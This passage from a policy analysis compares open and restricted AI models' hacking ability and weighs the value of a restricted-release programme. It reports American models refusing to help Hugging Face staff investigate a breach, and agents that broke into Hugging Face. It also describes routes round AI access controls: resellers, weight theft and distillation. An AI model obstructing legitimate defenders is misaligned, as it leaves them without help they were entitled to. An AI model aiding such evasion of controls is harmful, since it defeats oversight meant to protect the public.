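| Epoch AI | May | Best since January | 4 months | |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | | 6 to 7 months |

There is no good evidence that open models' lag on hacking is consistently longer or shorter than their general lag. Epoch AI's figures show a longer lag on hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was released in June and matched a model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on hacking. Epoch AI's two figures also describe different periods, since the May average largely predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which sharply raised the standard for hacking in April. An AISI report used other groups' data to put the general lag at four to eight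 months, which largely overlaps with the range for hacking.

The measured lag also depends on the hacking test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks, which each check one skill, and nearly seven months behind in a simulated network attack, perhaps because it was worse at hacking or at long tasks of any kind. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up before the April jump.

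Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's tests put it close to Mythos Preview. These findings are compatible because Epoch AI's index combines many hacking tests, while Anthropic's two tests concentrated on building exploits. Anthropic's tests are more relevant to defenders worried about N-days, and AISI's simulations are more relevant to those worried about long attacks on a network.

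A six-month lag makes a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At this rate, a model four to seven months behind can reliably do tasks about a third to a half as long as those the leading models can do. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, so the gap in ability between leading and open models was probably larger in spring.

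The lag is also a weaker guide than it seems to how much warning defenders will get. It is measured from a closed model's release, and companies have stronger models before then. Open models can also jump ahead suddenly, as GLM-5.3 did a few weeks after Kimi K3 failed to complete a single exploit.

### What shortens the delay

A rival laboratory can make progress on its own. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on the AI newsletter Interconnects, considers how Z.ai matched leading American models with a fairly small one. The simplest explanation it offers is that the company is very good at building models, having worked on the same series since 2021. Such progress would have happened however carefully Anthropic guarded Mythos Preview.

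Better use of an existing model can also close part of the gap with a withheld one. *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) describes reproducing the best-known Mythos find, the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Provos knew the code unusually well, since he had written the flaw in 1998. His open-source system divides an investigation into fixed stages, such as forming a hypothesis, building a test and confirming the result, and it doesn't let the model stop early by declaring that the code looks fine. Two public Claude models found the flaw with this system, and so did GLM-5.1, which Z.ai had released on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing.

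Provos concludes that finding flaws depends on organising the work and no longer needs a leading model. His experiment shows that older models could find this flaw, but he already knew it was there and could have kept adjusting his system until it found the flaw. An attacker searching for unknown flaws could not do this. Provos also did not test whether older models could build an exploit from the flaw, the task at which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead.

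Developers can also use distillation, which means training their own model to imitate the answers a competitor's stronger model gives to a great many questions. Restricting Mythos Preview made this hard, because a developer outside Glasswing needed an insider or a reseller to get its answers. Rivals could still question the public models, although safeguards would have blocked many of the answers about exploits. No published measurement shows how many months distillation saved Z.ai or anyone else.

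If someone stole a withheld model's weights, the delay would end at once. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, and at one byte each, a model of that size fits on a portable drive. Sharing weights with trusted people carries the same risk. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum. Glasswing's partners send requests to Anthropic's model but don't receive its weights, so a partner could misuse its access but could not leak the model.

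Resellers sell access to closed models to people the makers would refuse. They may open accounts with false details or use someone else's, then pass on their customers' requests. Resold access is less dangerous than stolen weights because the model's safeguards still apply and the company can close the account once it notices. But it defeats rules that depend on knowing who the customer is, and trusted-access programmes consist mainly of such rules.

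### What attackers used in autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that such attacks were getting cheaper because hacking software was widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets programs send requests to a model on its maker's servers. The hacking software was originally meant for authorised security tests. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission.

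Both routes avoid the restrictions on Mythos Preview. Open models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, but the NCSC did not name the models that attackers used. It also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. On that account, attackers gained speed and scale from AI and would not have needed a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain most from a capable model they can run privately, because it helps with every stage of a break-in.

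There was little public evidence of worse attacks. By 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert took this as an argument against banning open models. But the weights had been public for little more than a month, and when attackers run a model on their own machines, its maker has no records that could link an attack to it. In early November British officials had seen no rise in the exploitation of software flaws to match the surge in fixes (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later they described a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which often use stolen passwords or poor settings rather than software flaws.

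### How much the head start was worth

The value of Glasswing's 143 days depends on how close each flaw was to being fixed on users' machines by the end of them. If the model found a flaw on the first day, and reporting and fixing it took 60 days, users had 83 days to install the fix. By the formula from the first section, nearly all machines in the fast population and about 65% of those in the slow one would have it before GLM-5.3 arrived. If Anthropic had not yet told the maintainer about a flaw, as with about nine in ten of its open-source findings, the head start had so far protected nobody from it.

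Supporters of the restricted release can point to the partners, who fix their own code and whose products reach billions of people. Mozilla's 271 fixes reached Firefox users months before GLM-5.3 existed. An unrestricted release in April would have given attackers the model while these flaws were still open. Henry Papadatos, executive director of the non-profit SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that companies should not open dangerous capabilities to everyone, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

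Critics reply that Anthropic has given too little evidence of the benefit. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme good publicity, noted that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch, and objected to having to trust the company's figures. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Provos's experiment gives that claim some support, but the strongest case for restricting the model rests on how well it exploits flaws rather than how well it finds them.

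Most open-source maintainers were left out of Glasswing, which had a few hundred members at most. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the strongest tools. Z.ai used this gap to promote GLM-5.3. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, and offered to scan selected projects for flaws, according to Baptista and Chen.

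Safeguards can block defenders who already have an account. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models declined to help. The cohttp maintainer likewise turned to DeepSeek after Fable declined. A refusal was unlikely to stop attackers who could use an open model instead, so in these cases the restriction mostly delayed defenders.

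That objection is much stronger in December than it was in April, when no open model could build exploits like Mythos Preview's. It applies less to newer closed models. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026) describes another jump, so a restricted model can again be well ahead of anything attackers can download.

Wider access would not by itself shorten the queue of unfixed flaws, because maintainers who can't keep up with Anthropic's reports would also struggle with the flaws they found by running the model themselves. Anthropic now gives money to a foundation that helps maintainers sort reports, and it lets verified security professionals use its models with some safeguards off. Volunteer maintainers have to know about the access scheme and apply, the same obstacle IBBIS's applicants face.
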